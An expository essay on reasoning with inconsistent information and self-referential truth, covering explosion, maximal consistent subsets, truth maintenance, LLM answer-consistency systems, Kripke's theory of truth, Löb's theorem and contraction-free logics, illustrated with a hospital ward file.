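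On this view, explosion is valid and does no harm. But logic presumably has some bearing on what people should believe, and even a weak connection seems to cause trouble. *Explosion and Reasoning* (Sgaravatti, 2025) examines a principle used by two critics of explosion, Colin Caret and Mark Pinder. The principle is that people have a defeasible reason (one that further information can cancel) to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. If explosion is valid, a clerk who has accepted all five ward premises then has a reason to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, which is hard to accept even in a very weak sense of "reason". Pinder concludes that explosion is probably invalid. Caret argues that competent thinkers with inconsistent beliefs don't infer just anything from them, and that the best explanation is that not everything follows.

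Sgaravatti replies that even if these reasons exist, nobody can use them. To deduce a conclusion competently, a person has to respond, at least implicitly, to the argument's logical form. Someone who does this with an explosive argument can see that the same premises also entail the opposite conclusion, so the entailment has nothing to do with whether the conclusion is true. That defeats the reason as soon as anybody tries to rely on it. This account also explains Caret's observation without giving up explosion, since reasonable people avoid methods that could as easily have led them to a falsehood.

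However, a long derivation can exploit an inconsistency without the reasoner noticing. Sgaravatti allows for this, and holds that it isn't absurd to say the reasoner has a reason for the conclusion, since from her own point of view she reasoned carefully from justified premises. That may be right about a person, but it doesn't help with a theorem prover. A prover derives the claim about the Moon as readily as any other, without checking whether the argument is relevant, so its designer has to build in the restraint.

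In his lectures on the foundations of mathematics, Ludwig Wittgenstein advised, "just don't draw any conclusions from a contradiction". Alan Turing, who attended the lectures, replied that one could get any conclusion without going through the contradiction. E1 to E6 support Turing's point, since no line there has the form "A and not A". Sgaravatti mentions a version of Wittgenstein's advice that avoids this objection, which is to draw from inconsistent premises only those conclusions that a consistent subset of them would support. He restricts the principle about reasons in the same way, and finds it more plausible to give up the original principle than to accept inert reasons.

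### Three ways to make the ward file consistent

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor turned this restriction into a method. It starts from the maximal consistent subsets of the premises, which are the consistent selections that would become inconsistent if anyone added another premise. Any consistent selection from the ward file has to leave out at least one of (1), (2) and (3). Leaving out one is enough, because the remaining four premises can all be true together. So there are three maximal consistent subsets:

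| Left out | Kept | Does Ben get his medicine? | Has Ana been screened? | Is the Moon made of cheese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3) | (1), (2), (4), (5) | yes | yes | nothing follows |
| (2) | (1), (3), (4), (5) | yes | no | nothing follows |
| (1) | (2), (3), (4), (5) | yes | no | nothing follows |

*Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) explains that the method then accepts a conclusion if it follows classically from all of these subsets or, in a more permissive version, from at least one. The strict version yields the conclusion that Ben gets his medicine, but neither answer about Ana. The permissive version adds both answers about Ana, and neither version yields the claim about the Moon. A program that runs both versions can therefore handle all three questions properly.

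Within each subset, the reasoner keeps all of classical logic, including disjunctive syllogism. If the premises are consistent, the only maximal consistent subset is the full set of premises, and the method gives the same conclusions as classical logic. The method does not block the derivation from the Curry sentence K, because that derivation uses no premises and can be carried out in every subset.

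The permissive version can produce conclusions that contradict each other. If a program saved "Ana has been screened" and "Ana has not been screened" as ordinary facts and later reasoned from both, it could prove anything again. The strict version can accept a statement that no undisputed entry supports. "Ana is on the ward list or she has not been screened" follows from every subset, because the first two contain (1) and the last contains (3). A cautious reader might prefer to use only the premises that all the subsets share, here (4) and (5), which do not imply the statement. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) labels what follows from some subset "possible", what follows from every subset "plausible", and what follows from the shared premises "surest".

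*Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* suggests a rule in between, which accepts a conclusion when the premises contain an argument for it and none for its negation. Suppose the hospital adds the premise "if Ana has been screened, she wears a wristband". The subset without (3) implies that she wears one, and no subset implies that she doesn't, so this rule accepts that she does. The strict version does not, which seems better here because the only argument for the wristband depends on the disputed claim about her screening.

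### Ranking the entries

A hospital usually knows something about which entries to trust. Rescher already used this kind of information in his work on counterfactual suppositions. If we suppose that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, we have to give up either Bizet's French nationality or Verdi's Italian one, but nobody would give up the definition of "compatriot" to keep both. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024; an updated version of a 1992 article) generalises this to any partial ranking of premises by reliability.

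The procedure starts with the most reliable premise and works down, keeping each premise that is consistent with those already kept and skipping the rest. Roos's introductory example has the same form as Ana's entries, with the third premise ranked below the other two. With that ranking, the procedure keeps (1) and (2) from the ward file and skips (3), so "Ana has been screened" follows, which resolves the dispute.

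A ranking does not have to compare every pair of premises. The clerk may trust the screening rule (2) more than the two entries about Ana without knowing which entry to trust more. Roos then considers every complete ranking that fits what the clerk knows, and accepts the conclusions that follow under all of them. Some of these rankings keep (1) and others keep (3), so the question about Ana remains unresolved.

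No number of less reliable premises can outweigh a more reliable one. Roos defends this rule with the example of locating an object, where sight is normally a better guide than hearing, however many people heard the object somewhere else. The rule seems reasonable when the same echo could have misled all the listeners, but less so when ten nurses independently report something that one senior doctor denies. A mistaken ranking also does more damage than no ranking, because the system gives a confident answer instead of reporting the dispute. For example, if (3) was the correct entry, the system now records a screening that never happened.

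### A full stop or an "and"

The method's results depend on how the information is divided into premises. Suppose the clerk had joined (3) and (4) into one entry, "Ana has not been screened, and the pharmacy is open". The information is the same, but one of the three subsets now consists of (1), (2) and (5), without the statement that the pharmacy is open. The conclusion about Ben's medicine then follows from only two of the subsets, so the strict version loses the one clearly good conclusion in the file. The permissive version keeps it, and so does the rule that requires an argument for a conclusion and none against it.

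Paraconsistent logics like LP don't have this problem, because in them "A and B" is at least true exactly when A and B both are. Roos discusses the contrast and defends his own logic by arguing that if part of what someone says turns out to be wrong, a system that has to act on the information should not believe the rest either. This is a good argument when each premise is one witness's whole statement. In the ward file, however, the clerk may have used "and" only to save time, and then it would be better to split every entry into its smallest parts before looking for conflicts. Someone would still have to decide where to split, and statements with "if" or "or" don't divide as easily as those with "and".

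The number of subsets is a more practical limit. If ten patients each have three conflicting entries like Ana's, the file has 3^10, or 59,049, maximal consistent subsets. A program could treat the patients separately and check only thirty small selections, but a single rule that connects them, such as a limit on screenings per day, may make this impossible. Roos notes that the number of belief sets can grow exponentially with the number of minimal conflicts when the ranking leaves too many of them unresolved. Even finding only the largest consistent subset is NP-hard, as He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, so no known method is fast in every case.

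### Recording what each conclusion rests on

Computing all the subsets in advance is often unnecessary. A program called a truth maintenance system can record which premises it used for each conclusion and look for the conflicting ones only when it derives a contradiction. *PACMI* (2026), which applies this idea to the memory of language model agents (programs in which a model acts over many steps), describes two classic designs. Jon Doyle's 1979 system withdraws a conclusion when the reasons recorded for it no longer hold. Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, so it can keep several incompatible views of the file at once.

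In de Kleer's design, "Ana has been screened" gets the label {1, 2} and "Ben gets his medicine" gets {4, 5}. When the program derives the contradiction about Ana, it records {1, 2, 3} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that it must not use together. The derivation E1 to E6 would give the claim about the Moon the label {1, 2, 3}. Since that set is a nogood, the program deletes the label, which leaves the claim without support.

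The labels also help with the night porter's entry, "the pharmacy is not open". The program has to find the conflict between this entry and (4) without them, but it can then look up every conclusion whose label contains (4) and flag Ben's medicine for checking, instead of deriving everything again.

Formal argumentation gives similar results by letting arguments defeat each other. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung reduced the subject to a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them, without specifying the arguments' content. Roos shows how his own logic fits this pattern. If (3) is the least reliable of Ana's entries, then (1) and (2) together form an argument for withdrawing (3). This argument attacks every argument that uses (3), including the derivation of the claim about the Moon. Nothing attacks it, so it is accepted and the arguments that use (3) are rejected. The argument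 about Ben uses only (4) and (5), and nothing attacks it, so it is also accepted.

Without a ranking, there are three such arguments. Each uses two of Ana's entries against the third, and each attacks the other two arguments. A reasoner can consistently accept any one of them, and the three choices yield the three maximal consistent subsets in the table. Argumentation therefore settles the question about Ana no better than Rescher and Manor's method does, but it can show the clerk which entry he must reject to accept each answer.

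### Choosing among a language model's answers

Researchers have applied these ideas to contradictions among a model's own answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system, BeliefBank (2021), which stored the answers in a memory and used a solver to flip those that clashed with others. BeliefBank needed logical rules prepared in advance. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which instead used a second model to estimate the logical relations between answers.

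In ConCoRD, a language model first generates one or more answers to each question, with probabilities. An inference model, trained to predict whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, then compares the answers in pairs. Finally, an optimiser picks the combination of answers, one per question, that best fits both the probabilities and the estimated relations. In one example from the paper, "Tbilisi" is the most likely answer both for the capital of Georgia and for the capital of Afghanistan. The inference model marks the two answers as contradictory, and the optimiser changes the second to "Kabul".

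The optimiser solves a weighted MaxSAT problem. In the usual form of this problem, the solver must satisfy "hard" constraints but may violate "soft" ones, each of which has a weight. It looks for the assignment that minimises the total weight of the violated constraints. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to scheduling. If the five ward premises are soft constraints and (3) has the lowest weight, the solver gives up (3). If all the weights are equal, it gives up one of Ana's three entries arbitrarily, and the result doesn't show the dispute unless somebody asks for the other equally good solutions. Because weights add up, five porters' notes with a weight of 1 each would outweigh a doctor's entry with a weight of 4, which Roos's ranking would never allow.

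Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on Macaw, a question-answering model, with yes-or-no questions such as whether a sparrow has feet. ConCoRD raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed and false positives) of the large version of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914. It also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, from 0.656 to 0.706. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

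An optimiser can remove a contradiction by changing the answer that was right. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with a hand-gathered set, the large Macaw model's answers became slightly more consistent (from 0.920 to 0.934) but clearly less accurate (F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.862).

ConCoRD compares answers only in pairs, so it can miss the contradiction among the ward premises. Any two of (1), (2) and (3) are compatible, so even a perfect pairwise check would find no contradiction in the file. The inference model might detect a conflict between (1) and (3) if it had learned the screening rule from its training data, but that data is unlikely to include one hospital's rules.

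*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) has the same limitation. It protects models that answer from retrieved web pages, some of which an attacker may have altered. It finds the largest sets of documents in which no two contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked higher. In an example with five documents, the largest sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, and the system chooses {1, 2, 3}. Because size comes before rank, three low-ranked documents that agree would be chosen over two high-ranked ones that contradict them.

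QXR, a system by He and colleagues, drops the pairwise restriction by asking a language model whether a whole group of claims can be true together. It searches for a minimal conflicting group by splitting the claims. With the ward file, it might separate (1) and (2) from (3), (4) and (5). Each half is consistent, so the conflict must involve claims from both. Holding (1) and (2) fixed, the system shrinks the other half to (3). It then holds (3) fixed and finds that the conflict requires both (1) and (2). Next, it deletes a small set of claims whose removal breaks every conflict found so far, and repeats the check.

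On sets of claims drawn from two fact-checking datasets and from conflicting retrieved documents, QXR kept substantially more of the valid claims than a single prompt that judged everything at once, and its precision stayed high. With a correct judge, QXR would delete one of Ana's three entries from the ward file and preserve the answer about Ben, but its answer about Ana would depend on which entry it deleted. QXR can also return the groups of conflicting claims, which a program could use to report that the matter is disputed. QXR's guarantees assume that the judge makes no mistakes. When a real model is the judge, wrongly judging even one set consistent leaves a contradiction in place, and wrongly judging one inconsistent causes good claims to be deleted.

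*ArbGraph* (2026) is closer to argumentation. It splits retrieved documents into small claims, links them by support and contradiction, and repeatedly adjusts each claim's credibility based on the claims linked to it. It suppresses the weak claims before the model writes its answer. Using small claims reduces the problem with "and", but readers of the answer may never learn that the sources disagreed.

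Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, combine a language model with an exact solver. Their benchmark has 390 case files with several related questions each. After every answer, the solver checks whether the file and all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, it identifies the conflicting answers, and the model revises the latest one or, if necessary, withdraws an earlier one. The share of question sets with jointly consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Some of that rise follows from the method's design, because the repair loop enforces the same consistency that the score measures. Two other findings are more informative: the accuracy of individual answers changed little, and the improvement did not come from answering "unknown" more often.

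This method assumes that the case file is consistent. The ward premises would fail the solver's check before the model had answered anything, and revising the answers could not fix this. One of the method's measures counts how often an answer turns a consistent state into an inconsistent one. For the ward file, this count would be zero, because the state would be inconsistent from the start.

### When the model has to record its own reasons

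Language model agents keep notes between tasks, and a note can remain after the evidence for it no longer holds. Several systems from 2026 therefore bring back truth maintenance. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) tracks which statements in a conversation depend on which others. When someone retracts a statement, finding everything that depended on it takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns. On one benchmark, the system used 4.7 to 7.7 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per question than a system that retrieves old passages. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent records what each of its verdicts depends on. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and required 37% fewer checks.

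Both results depend on accurate records of what each statement was based on. *Grounded Continuation* recovers every affected statement when it has the true dependencies, and the saving in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* depends on how fully the writer of the memory records the reasons. Doyle's and de Kleer's programs could rely on such records because a rule-based reasoner tracks which premises it uses. A language model that writes "Ben gets his medicine" has to identify the basis for that statement afterwards. In *PACMI*, too, a model has to work out from ordinary language how new evidence bears on old notes.

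*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) questions whether such reports are reliable enough. Earlier studies found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its answer, and that some of that reasoning can be deleted without changing the answer. *Keep Your Receipts* gives the surviving evidence back to the model that wrote the note and checks whether it produces the note again. In the ward file, this would mean removing (4) and checking whether the model still concludes that Ben gets his medicine. Asking a second model whether the remaining evidence supports the note isn't enough, because the evidence may support a note that the first model would no longer have written. The check requires another model call for each note, and a note whose evidence is intact could be lost if the model happens to answer differently on the second run.

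## Restricting what a sentence may say about its own truth

Selecting a consistent part of the ward file does not stop the derivation from K, the sentence "if K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese", because that derivation relies on the truth rules, at C2 and C5, and not on the file. Someone who wants to keep all of classical logic can ask whether those rules should apply to a sentence like K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such responses "topic-specific". Their defenders accept that a theory with a Curry sentence for every statement is trivial, but deny that a properly built theory of truth has such sentences. Any such repair should also deal with the liar sentence N, "N is not true", since the liar derivation uses the same truth rules.

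### A separate "true" for each level

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a classical language able to describe its own sentences cannot define truth for all of them. He instead defined truth for each language in a richer one, which creates a hierarchy of levels. Level 0 contains sentences like "the pharmacy is open" and has no word for truth. Level 1 adds the word "true₁", which applies only to sentences of level 0. Level 2 adds "true₂" for sentences up to level 1, and so on without end.

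K has to use one of these words. If it uses "true₁", K belongs to level 1, but "true₁" applies only to level 0, so "K is true₁" is ungrammatical. Line C1 consists of that phrase, so the derivation fails at its first line. The phrase is also the "if" part of K, so K itself is not a sentence. A higher subscript doesn't help, because it raises K's level too. The liar sentence fails for the same reason.

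According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), few theorists today ban such sentences outright. The rest let people write K but withhold the truth rules from it. A reasoner may then suppose that K is true₁, but may not go on to C2. Supposing that K is true₂ yields "if K is true₁, then the Moon is made of cheese", but the reasoner can't apply modus ponens, because it requires "K is true₁" and the reasoner has only "K is true₂".

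The hierarchy avoids the paradox but is awkward. English has one word "true", and people say "it's true that it's true that two and two make four" without choosing subscripts. Defenders of the hierarchy must also reject the phrase "true at some level", because a Curry sentence that used it would bring the paradox back. They then have to explain why a phrase that seems clear has no meaning.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, raised a more damaging objection. Suppose that Richard Nixon and his former counsel John Dean each say one of these things about the Watergate scandal:

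- Dean: All of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false.
- Nixon: Everything Dean says about Watergate is false.

Each man means his statement to cover the other's. A statement can cover another only if it has the higher level, so no assignment of levels lets both men say what they mean. Yet their statements are often easy to judge. If anything else Dean has said about Watergate is true, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true. With different facts, we would have to judge Dean's statement first.

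The right level therefore depends on what the two men have said elsewhere, and both may be unaware of this. A program that translates text into Tarski's notation has the same problem, because it must choose a subscript before it has worked out the facts.

A program that tried to remove the dangerous sentences could easily find K, but Kripke shows that it could not find them all by inspecting their wording or meaning. Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false," which is an ordinary sentence. Suppose also that everything else Jones has said about Watergate is true, and that Nixon's other assertions about it are half true and half false. If Nixon then says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," each of the two statements is true if and only if it is false, although neither speaker has done anything odd. Kripke concludes that statements about truth are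 unavoidably risky, and that a good theory has to allow for the risk.

### Working up from statements that do not mention truth

Kripke's own theory has a single word "true", which may lack a value for some sentences. For compound sentences he uses the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. These are the Belnap-Dunn tables given earlier with every row and column for "both" deleted, and with "neither" read as "unknown". The construction runs as follows:

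1. Treat every claim of the form "A is true" as unknown.
2. Evaluate every statement by the strong Kleene tables. Those that don't mention truth get their ordinary values.
3. Count "A is true" as true if A came out true and as false if A came out false. Otherwise leave it unknown.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

A statement that gets a value keeps it, because under the truth tables, replacing an unknown part with "true" or "false" can settle an unknown compound but never change a settled one. Each round therefore only adds values, and the process stops when a round adds none. With finitely many statements this takes finitely many rounds, but an infinite language may need infinitely many rounds and then more after those. Kripke calls the result the least fixed point, and a statement is grounded if it has a value there.

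Dean's and Nixon's statements now cause no difficulty. Suppose that Dean also said "there was a break-in", which is true, and that Nixon's other statements about Watergate are plainly false. The first evaluation settles the truth values of those statements. In the second, Nixon's "everything Dean says is false" becomes false, because Dean's statement about the break-in is a counterexample. In the third, Dean's statement about Nixon becomes true. The facts determine this order, without anyone assigning a level to either statement beforehand.

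We can read K as "K is not true, or the Moon is made of cheese". The claim about the Moon is false, so K's value depends entirely on "K is not true", which is unknown as long as K is, so K is never settled. If the second half had been a true statement, such as "the pharmacy is open", K would have been true in the first round. So whether a Curry sentence is grounded can depend on facts unrelated to truth or self-reference.

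This can become a rule for reasoning in two ways. One keeps classical logic and applies the truth rules only to statements already known to be grounded, which stops the Curry derivation at C2. The other keeps the truth rules for every sentence and treats the unknowns as part of the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox* counts Kripke's theory among those that can contain Curry sentences without becoming trivial. But the second approach must give up the ordinary rule of conditional proof, which fails at C4 because "If K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese" is itself unknown.

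### Three statements in a circle

The first rule is cautious, and its caution has a price. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, which tests language models on circular statements, gives this example:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

Every statement starts as unknown. A stays unknown because B is unknown, and B stays unknown because C is. Both halves of C are unknown, so C stays unknown too. The first round changes nothing, so the construction stops without assigning any values. Bae notes that this happens in every circular system whose statements refer only to each other and where no constant supplies a value.

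But the three statements do have a solution, and checking all eight combinations finds it. A row fails if it gives some statement a value that disagrees with what the statement claims:

| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | B fails, because C is not false |
| true | true | false | fits |
| true | false | true | A fails, because B is not true |
| true | false | false | A fails, because B is not true |
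| false | true | true | A fails, because B is true |
| false | true | false | A fails, because B is true |
| false | false | true | C fails, because B is not true |
| false | false | false | B fails, because C is false |

Only one row fits, with A and B true and C false. Kripke's rounds can't reach it because they use only values that are already settled, not suppositions. Bae compares this to the equation x = 2x − 3. Repeatedly substituting 2x − 3 for x never ends, although x = 3 solves the equation.

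One outside fact, such as independent confirmation of A, would have been enough to start the rounds. The next round would make C false, because its first half would be false, and the round after that would make B true. Without such a fact, a rule that admits only grounded statements excludes all three. The rule is safe, because every grounded statement has the same value in all fixed points, but it also rejects cases that a person could easily solve by hand. This limitation matters outside puzzles too, since rules, policies and specifications often refer to one another.

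Searching for an assignment of truth values that fits every statement has two problems. The number of combinations doubles with each statement, so thirty statements have more than a billion, though a good solver rarely has to check them all. The worse problem is that the search can reproduce Curry's argument. Suppose we give a solver the constraint "K is true exactly when K is not true or the Moon is made of cheese" and let it treat the Moon's composition as an unknown. If the claim about the Moon is false, K is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. The only assignment that fits therefore makes both K and the claim about the Moon true.

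The circle of A, B and C was harmless because its sentences referred only to one another. A program can safely use search for such circles if it doesn't use the search to answer questions that aren't about truth. If the file has no information about what the Moon is made of, the program should not be able to use K to reach a conclusion about it.

Kripke's framework has a principled version of this restriction. The least fixed point is only one of many. The rounds could also start with A and B true and C false, and those values would persist. So would either value for "this sentence is true". The liar sentence has no value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence. He calls a fixed point intrinsic if it conflicts with no other fixed point, and proves that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point. This fixed point includes the solution for A, B and C, because no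 fixed point gives them different values. It leaves "this sentence is true" without a value, because either choice would be arbitrary.

However, the largest intrinsic fixed point doesn't include every unique solution. Suppose D is "D is true" and E is "D and E are both false". If D were false, E would be true exactly when it was false, so the only consistent assignment of true and false makes D true and E false. But once gaps are allowed, D can also be false with E left unknown, so D has no intrinsic value. I think this is right, because the only argument for D was that denying it would make E paradoxical, and a similar argument could be given for any false claim, such as that the Moon is made of cheese.

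### Saying that the liar sentence is not true

Kripke's rounds never make N true, so N is not true. But N is the sentence "N is not true", so it seems to be true after all. The theory handles the liar by adding a status besides "true" and "false", but the paradox recurs when we describe that status. Philosophers call this kind of objection revenge.

Kripke's theory avoids the contradiction only because its language cannot express the first conclusion. "N is not true" has no truth value when N has none. "N is neither true nor false" doesn't express the conclusion either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory's rules make it equivalent to "N is both true and false". Kripke had to describe N's status in a richer language, the one he wrote his paper in, and he admits that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

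One reply is that this is no great loss. Kripke thinks his construction models how people use "true" before they start thinking about the paradoxes, and that the remark that N is not true belongs to a later stage, when they reflect on the construction. Vann McGee and Scott Soames have likewise argued, in effect, that a theory of truth doesn't have to express this further fact. That seems fair for a program that checks a hospital file, because it can list N as "no value" in a separate report without using the file's word "true". The difficulty would return if someone copied the report into the file and reasoned from it as though "no value" meant "not true".

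Hartry Field tries to express the missing fact by adding the phrase "determinately true", so that we can say N is not determinately true. But the new phrase allows a new paradoxical sentence, "this sentence is not determinately true". Field responds with an infinite series of ever stronger versions of "determinately", each of which can describe the paradoxical sentences that the earlier versions produce. This lets him say more than Kripke could, though readers who disliked Tarski's subscripts may not find it much better.

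We can also count every sentence without a value as not true, which Kripke calls closing off. The language becomes fully classical again, and "N is not true" is now correct in it. But that statement is N, so the theory asserts N while denying that N is true. Likewise, it accepts K, because K's "if" part is now false, and stops the Curry derivation at C5, the step from K to "K is true". Kripke comments that the closed-off "true" no longer expresses truth for the closed-off language. In *How to Conquer the Liar*, Čulina defends closing off and argues that the right model of "true" is the largest intrinsic fixed point together with its classical closure. On this account, the closure shifts the meaning of "true" so that we can say the original evaluation failed.

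William Reinhardt and later Andrew Bacon observed that the oddity about asserting N affects closing off and every other classical theory that applies the truth rules only to sentences that pass some test. Call a sentence admissible if it passes, and let W be "if W is admissible, then W is not true". Suppose that W is admissible. Then the truth rules apply to it, and W is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. So W is not admissible. But then the "if" part of W is false, so classical logic counts W as correct. The theory has therefore proved both W and that W fails the test. This is not a contradiction, but a program built this way can't treat having proved a sentence as grounds for admitting it.

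Contextualists such as Tyler Burge think that this sort of reasoning should be taken at face value. On their view, "true" works a little like "here", in that its range depends on the context. When we first consider N, it falls outside that range. When we reflect and conclude that N is correct after all, we are using "true" with a wider range. The two conclusions don't conflict, because "true" has a different range in each. Burge's levels also come from the conversation rather than from a subscript fixed in advance, which partly answers the objection about Dean and Nixon. But he lacks independent evidence that the English word shifts in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint, that avoiding a paradox does not show that natural language contains the device that avoids it.

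### Why "provable" is safer than "true"

Kurt Gödel's work shows that a formal language containing arithmetic cannot ban self-reference. Numbers can serve as codes for sentences and proofs, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what arithmetic can prove. For any statement B in the language, arithmetic has a sentence H that amounts to "if H is provable, then B". H looks just like a Curry sentence, and the language cannot forbid it without forbidding ordinary statements about numbers.

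Nevertheless, H doesn't prove B. The truth rules work in both directions, but arithmetic has a rule for provability in only one. When arithmetic proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable, but it has no general step from "A is provable" to A. The Curry derivation needs such a step at C2.

Martin Löb asked what happens if arithmetic has the missing step for one particular statement. His theorem, published in 1955, is that if arithmetic proves "if B is provable, then B", it already proves B. Here "provable" means provable in arithmetic itself, and the theorem also holds for stronger systems of the same kind. The proof needs two more facts, both of which arithmetic can establish about itself. If a conditional and its "if" part are provable, so is its "then" part. And if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. With these, the proof runs closely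 alongside Curry's:

| Curry's derivation, with "true" | Löb's proof, with "provable" |
|---|---|
| Suppose that K is true. | Suppose that H is provable. |
| So if K is true, the Moon is made of cheese. (truth rule) | So "if H is provable, then B" is provable. (this is H) |
| | "H is provable" is also provable. |
| So the Moon is made of cheese. | So B is provable, and therefore B. (the theorem's assumption about B) |
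| Hence, if K is true, the Moon is made of cheese. | Hence, if H is provable, then B. |
| This is K, so K is true. | This is H, and arithmetic has just proved it, so H is provable. |
| So the Moon is made of cheese. | So B. |

The proofs differ mainly in their middle steps. Curry's reasoner goes straight from "K is true" to K. Löb's reasons only about what is provable until it reaches "B is provable". It then uses the assumption that if B is provable, B is true, and this is the only step where it goes from a sentence being provable to the sentence itself. Without that assumption, the proof stops at "B is provable", and H, a sentence about numbers, does not lead to B.

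Löb's proof resembles the truth version of Curry's paradox because the referee who suggested that version was commenting on the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Johan van Benthem contrasting this with Gödel, who started from a familiar paradox about truth and arrived at a theorem about provability.

Löb's theorem limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Arithmetic can prove "if B is provable, then B" only for statements B that it also proves. For example, let B be "0 = 1". Since arithmetic refutes 0 = 1, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

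Outside formal systems, mathematicians assume that if something is provable, meaning that there is some correct argument for it, then it is true. They also assume that once they have proved something, it is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a theory with both principles and a suitable self-referential sentence proves anything, in a version of the paradox of the Knower. A designer who adds the rule "whatever this system proves is true" to a reasoner that can describe its own proofs runs the same risk. A stronger system can prove that everything arithmetic proves is true, but it can't prove the same about itself unless it is inconsistent.

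## Restricting the rules that make a self-referential conditional prove its conclusion

Limiting the truth rules blocks the derivation from K, "if K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese". But someone who thinks "K is true" means no more than K will want those rules to hold for every sentence, so they have to look for the mistake in the logic instead. Giving up explosion isn't enough, because the relevant logics E and R are both paraconsistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the logics that a Curry sentence still makes trivial.

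According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the derivation needs only three principles besides the truth rules: every statement follows from itself (identity), modus ponens holds, and if A entails "if A then B", then "if A then B" is provable outright (a form of contraction).

The Logic of Paradox (LP) is also paraconsistent, but K does not make it trivial. Under LP's "if", K is equivalent to "K is not true, or the Moon is made of cheese". If the claim about the Moon is false, K has the same value as its own denial, so its value must be "both". LP also proves K. Either K is true or it is not. If it is true, the truth rule gives K, and if it is not, the first half of K holds. So C4 and C5, which assert K and "K is true", hold in LP. Only the final step, which concludes that the Moon is made of cheese, fails, because it uses modus ponens, which is invalid for LP's "if". LP therefore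 avoids triviality because its conditional is weak, and its tolerance of contradictions does not help.

### An assumption that has to be paid for twice

The derivation uses one assumption twice, which is easier to see when it is written as sequents. A sequent lists the assumptions to the left of ⊢, once for each use, and the conclusion to the right. Let T be "K is true" and M be "the Moon is made of cheese", so K is "if T then M".

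| Line | Sequent | Reason | Earlier line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | T ⊢ T | identity | C1 |
| Q2 | T ⊢ if T then M | Q1, truth rule | C2 |
| Q3 | T, T ⊢ M | Q1 and Q2, modus ponens | |
| **Q4** | **T ⊢ M** | **Q3, contraction** | **C3** |
| Q5 | ⊢ if T then M | Q4, conditional proof | C4 |
| Q6 | ⊢ T | Q5, truth rule | C5 |
| Q7 | ⊢ M | Q5 and Q6, modus ponens | C6 |

A logic without contraction accepts Q3 and rejects Q4. Moh Shaw-Kwei first proposed this kind of response in 1954. Ordinary proof notation hides the use of contraction. Bimbó (2006) reproduces a proof of the paradox in which the assumption appears twice under a single label, and conditional proof cancels both occurrences at once. *Curry and Fitch on Paradox* (2008) describes a system that blocks contraction by letting conditional proof cancel only one occurrence.

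Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi (2022), in *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers*, prove that unrestricted truth rules are consistent with a logic without contraction. They show how to rewrite any proof that goes through an intermediate result as one that reaches its conclusion directly. On their measure of length, the new proof is never longer than the two parts it replaces, so the rewriting eventually stops. Since no direct proof ends in a contradiction, the system is consistent. Contraction would break this argument, because removing an intermediate result that a proof uses twice can mean copying its whole derivation.

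Dropping contraction also blocks some ordinary arguments. Suppose the ward file also contains (6): "if the pharmacy is open, then, if Ben gets his medicine, he goes home today". The clerk uses (4), "the pharmacy is open", with (5) to conclude that Ben gets his medicine. She then needs (4) again to use (6). Without contraction, she can use each copy of (4) only once, so she can't conclude that Ben goes home. She could write (4) down twice, but the second copy would add no information.

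If (6) had said "if the pharmacy is open *and* Ben gets his medicine", the answer would depend on what "and" means, because logic without contraction has two kinds of conjunction. To prove a "multiplicative" conjunction, a reasoner needs separate assumptions for each half, so Ben stays in hospital. The halves of an "additive" conjunction can share assumptions, so he goes home, but a reasoner who later draws on that conjunction may use only one of its halves. English uses "and" for both kinds, so a program that translates the file would have to choose between them.

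Haskell Curry disliked changing the logic of "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox*, he thought the available logics were either ad hoc or not "adequate for mathematics". Mathematicians reuse a lemma as often as they need it.

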